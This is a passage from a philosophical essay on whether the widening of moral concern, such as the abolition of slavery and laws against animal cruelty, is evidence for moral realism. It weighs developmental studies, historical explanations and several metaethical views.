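| One human or one dog: saved the human | 35% | 85% |
| One human or one dog: saved the dog | 28% | 8% |
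| One human or one pig: saved the human | 57% | 93% |
| One human or one pig: saved the pig | 18% | 3% |

When Wilks et al. asked children and adults to choose between saving one human and saving 100 dogs, 71% of children chose the dogs, while 61% of adults chose the human. Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent and sentient humans, dogs and pigs are, so different beliefs about animals' minds do not seem to explain the gap. The pattern was much the same when Wilks et al. asked 61 other children and 64 other adults what someone who always does the right thing would do.

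*Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) used a story about magical snow to separate the effects of species and intelligence. The snow made some humans and monkeys very clever and others much less so, but all could feel the same pain and emotions. In the United States and Spain, children were less likely than adults to favour a human over a monkey, even when the two were equally clever.

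These results complicate Singer's claim that reason widens concern. Adults reason better than seven-year-olds, but they give animals less weight. Marshall and colleagues suggest that adults may have learned from their culture that humans are special, or that young children may not understand what people give up to help others. They also report a study in which younger children in five countries thought that even strangers had to help a child in need. Older children in Germany and the United States mostly thought that only parents had to, while older children in Uganda were more likely than younger ones to think that strangers had to.

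The findings show that moral concern can widen or narrow as people grow up, but not which change brings them closer to the truth. People who think a human life is worth more than 100 dogs will say that the adults have learned something, while those who disagree will say that they have picked up a prejudice. A history of moral opinion likewise can show how concern has changed, but not whether the change brought people closer to the truth.

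### Security, trade and power

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell attribute the widening of moral concern to safety and prosperity. In their view, people evolved to be wary of outsiders when disease, violence or scarcity made outsiders dangerous, and can be more inclusive when these threats recede. They regard greater inclusiveness as real progress, but an anti-realist could also accept their explanation.

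Huemer considers a similar hypothesis and objects that aristocrats were the safest people in earlier societies, yet they oppressed everyone else. But aristocrats lived off other people's labour, so they stood to lose from equality even if they were safe from hunger. The international evidence gives the hypothesis some indirect support. Across 36 countries, Kirkland et al. (2022) found wider moral circles where people trusted one another more, but no link with income inequality. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries and also found that people in countries with broader trust were less partial to those close to them. They think their results are consistent with the idea that economic incentives and democracy help shape how far altruism reaches.

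A realist can accept all of this. Prosperity helped astronomers buy telescopes, but they still discovered Jupiter's moons. Similarly, fear may distort people's judgement about outsiders, and security may remove the distortion. But Harman's challenge about the burning cat applies here too, since prosperity and sympathy might explain why people turned against slavery without our having to assume that it was unjust.

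Trade could widen concern because merchants gain from treating foreigners as people who keep promises. Trade cannot be the whole explanation, since the Atlantic slave trade grew enormously after slavery had largely disappeared from north-western Europe. Power matters too. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, won their freedom by revolt, and politicians have often extended the vote when they needed new supporters. If power explains the widening, groups that can fight, strike or vote should gain protection first.

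Animals can do none of these things, yet in 1822 the British Parliament outlawed cruelty to cattle, eleven years before it voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire. Power therefore does not fully explain the widening of moral concern, and campaigners' arguments probably mattered too.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, provide evidence that arguments affect moral opinion. They estimated how opinion on 33 moral issues had changed in 94 societies, and separately studied the arguments on each side. Opinion tended to move towards positions that people could defend by appealing to harm, fairness or liberty. This tendency was stronger in societies where people relied more on such arguments.

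This is what a realist would expect if harm, fairness and liberty really are what matters. But these arguments could also spread because nearly everybody dislikes being hurt, cheated or controlled, whereas an appeal to a sacred text persuades mainly people who already accept it.

### Concern that narrowed

Huemer says it is hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. However, people who hold today's values choose which issues go into the history of moral progress. If defenders of empire had prevailed, their textbooks might describe moral progress as the steady spread of order and obedience, and the equality of peoples as a superstition humanity had outgrown.

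A historian who started from older values would notice that moral concern has also narrowed in several ways. Many societies have held that the living owe food, rituals and obedience to their ancestors, and that gods can be wronged. After a naval battle in 406 BC, the Athenians executed six generals who, according to one ancient account, were charged with failing to recover the bodies of the dead. Few modern governments would execute anyone for that. Many people have also stopped believing that a grove or a mountain has moral claims of its own.

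The Whanganui River in New Zealand became a legal person under a 2012 agreement. Crimston and colleagues mention this as an example of expanding moral boundaries, but the local Māori had long regarded the river as an ancestor. For them the agreement restored a status that colonial law had ignored.

Singer's supporters can answer that most of these losses resulted from changes in belief about what exists. People who no longer think that ancestors can go hungry have no reason to feed them, but they may care about hunger as much as before. This answer seems right for many ancestors and gods. But widening concern often has a similar explanation. People learned that claims about the inferior abilities of women and of other races were false, and that more animals can feel pain than they had supposed. An error theorist can accept these discoveries, because they were not moral discoveries.

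The historical record supports moral realism only if it includes people who already knew the relevant facts about a group and later came to see that the group mattered. Slavery provides some cases. Slave owners who used the whip knew that it hurt, and John Newton had seen the conditions on slave ships before he condemned them.

### What progress means without independent facts

The main views differ over whether a society of slave owners would be making a mistake if its members had no false beliefs about the people they enslaved and no conflicts among their values.

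| View | What moral progress is | Are the owners mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Beliefs come closer to the moral facts | Yes, whatever they think or would think |
| Korsgaard's constructivism | People recognise what being an agent already commits them to | Yes, if her argument for the value of humanity works |
| Street's constructivism | People follow through on what they already value | No, though others have reason to stop them |
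| Expressivism | Attitudes change in ways the speaker endorses | Yes, but this is itself a moral judgement |
| Relativism | Beliefs or practices improve by the standards of some framework | By our standards, but not by theirs |
| Error theory | There is none, though people may suffer less | Only if they think slavery is morally permissible |

Real slave owners were seldom so consistent. Americans who declared that all men were created equal kept slaves, and abolitionists pointed out the contradiction. Street can therefore say that many real owners failed to see what their own values required. Members of a society also have different standpoints. Even if the owners in the imaginary society had no reason to free anyone, the people they enslaved would have strong reasons to resist. Street can say this without appealing to independent moral facts.

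In *The Varieties of Moral Improvement* (2016), Arruda argues that constructivists need to explain moral progress at least as much as realists do, and that they must show how people can become better moral agents, who are moved by the right judgements. She compares Street and Korsgaard with Carla Bagnoli, who treats constructivism as a view about practical reason, and concludes that only Bagnoli's version fully succeeds. Street could reply that progress requires less than this, since a man who frees his slaves because he finally acts on his own belief in equality has improved by any ordinary standard.

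Relativists can also appeal to a society's deeper commitments, but this doesn't help if those commitments are consistent with slavery. Wong, who thinks a morality must help people cooperate, could call a slave society's code inadequate if it led to constant revolt, but that objection would not apply to a stable society whose slaves had given up hope.

Quasi-realists can easily condemn the imaginary owners. It is harder for them to explain how *we* might be wrong, as Newton once was. Blackburn suggests that someone who worries about this is worrying that her attitude would change if she became better informed, more imaginative or more consistent. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this leaves no room for error in an attitude that would survive every such improvement. A quasi-realist could then say that other people's most stable attitudes might be mistaken but that hers could not be, which seems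 smug. She can reply that she never knows which of her attitudes would survive, so she still has reason to be humble. But a realist can say more simply that even her most carefully considered opinion about octopuses might be false.

### What would count as discovery

Independent agreement would be good evidence that people were detecting something. Suppose that a society has a 90% chance of giving up slavery within a few centuries if its members can recognise moral truth, and a 50% chance if they cannot. These figures are invented, but they show why independence matters. If ten societies gave up slavery without influencing one another, that outcome would be about 357 times as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second:

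(0.9 ÷ 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 357

If one society gave it up and the other nine copied or obeyed that society, the figure would be only 1.8, because even willing imitation is not independent evidence. The history of abolition is closer to this second case. Britain used its navy and a network of treaties to suppress the slave trade, colonial governments ended legal slavery in much of Africa, and Saudi Arabia abolished slavery in 1962 after pressure from abroad.

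Moral knowledge should also survive hard times, as knowledge of astronomy did when Europe became poorer and more frightened in the 1930s. But Germany, one of the best-educated countries in the world, took away its Jewish population's citizenship in 1935 and murdered millions of Jews within a decade. Huemer can call this a terrible interruption of a longer trend. Still, it fits the view that inclusive attitudes depend on security better than the view that people had made a discovery and would keep it.

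Better evidence for realism is that people sometimes widen their moral concern at their own expense. British taxpayers spent £20 million, a huge sum at the time, compensating slave owners for abolition, and most of the campaigners had nothing to gain. This counts against explaining the wider concern only by self-interest, but not against explaining it by sympathy and consistency.

Even independent and lasting agreement would not show that moral facts are stance-independent. Korsgaard thinks all agents are committed to valuing humanity, so she would also expect people in different societies to converge as they reflected. Such convergence would count against relativism and against Street's claim that agents with different starting points may never agree, but it would not favour Huemer over Korsgaard.

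Animals could provide the most informative test, because they cannot revolt, vote or trade. If many societies that had little contact with one another stopped boiling octopuses alive, although this left them somewhat worse off and they had learned nothing new about octopus pain, explanations based on power and self-interest would look weak. So far the record is mixed. Laws against cruelty have spread since 1822, but people now kill tens of billions of land animals a year for food, far more than when those laws began.
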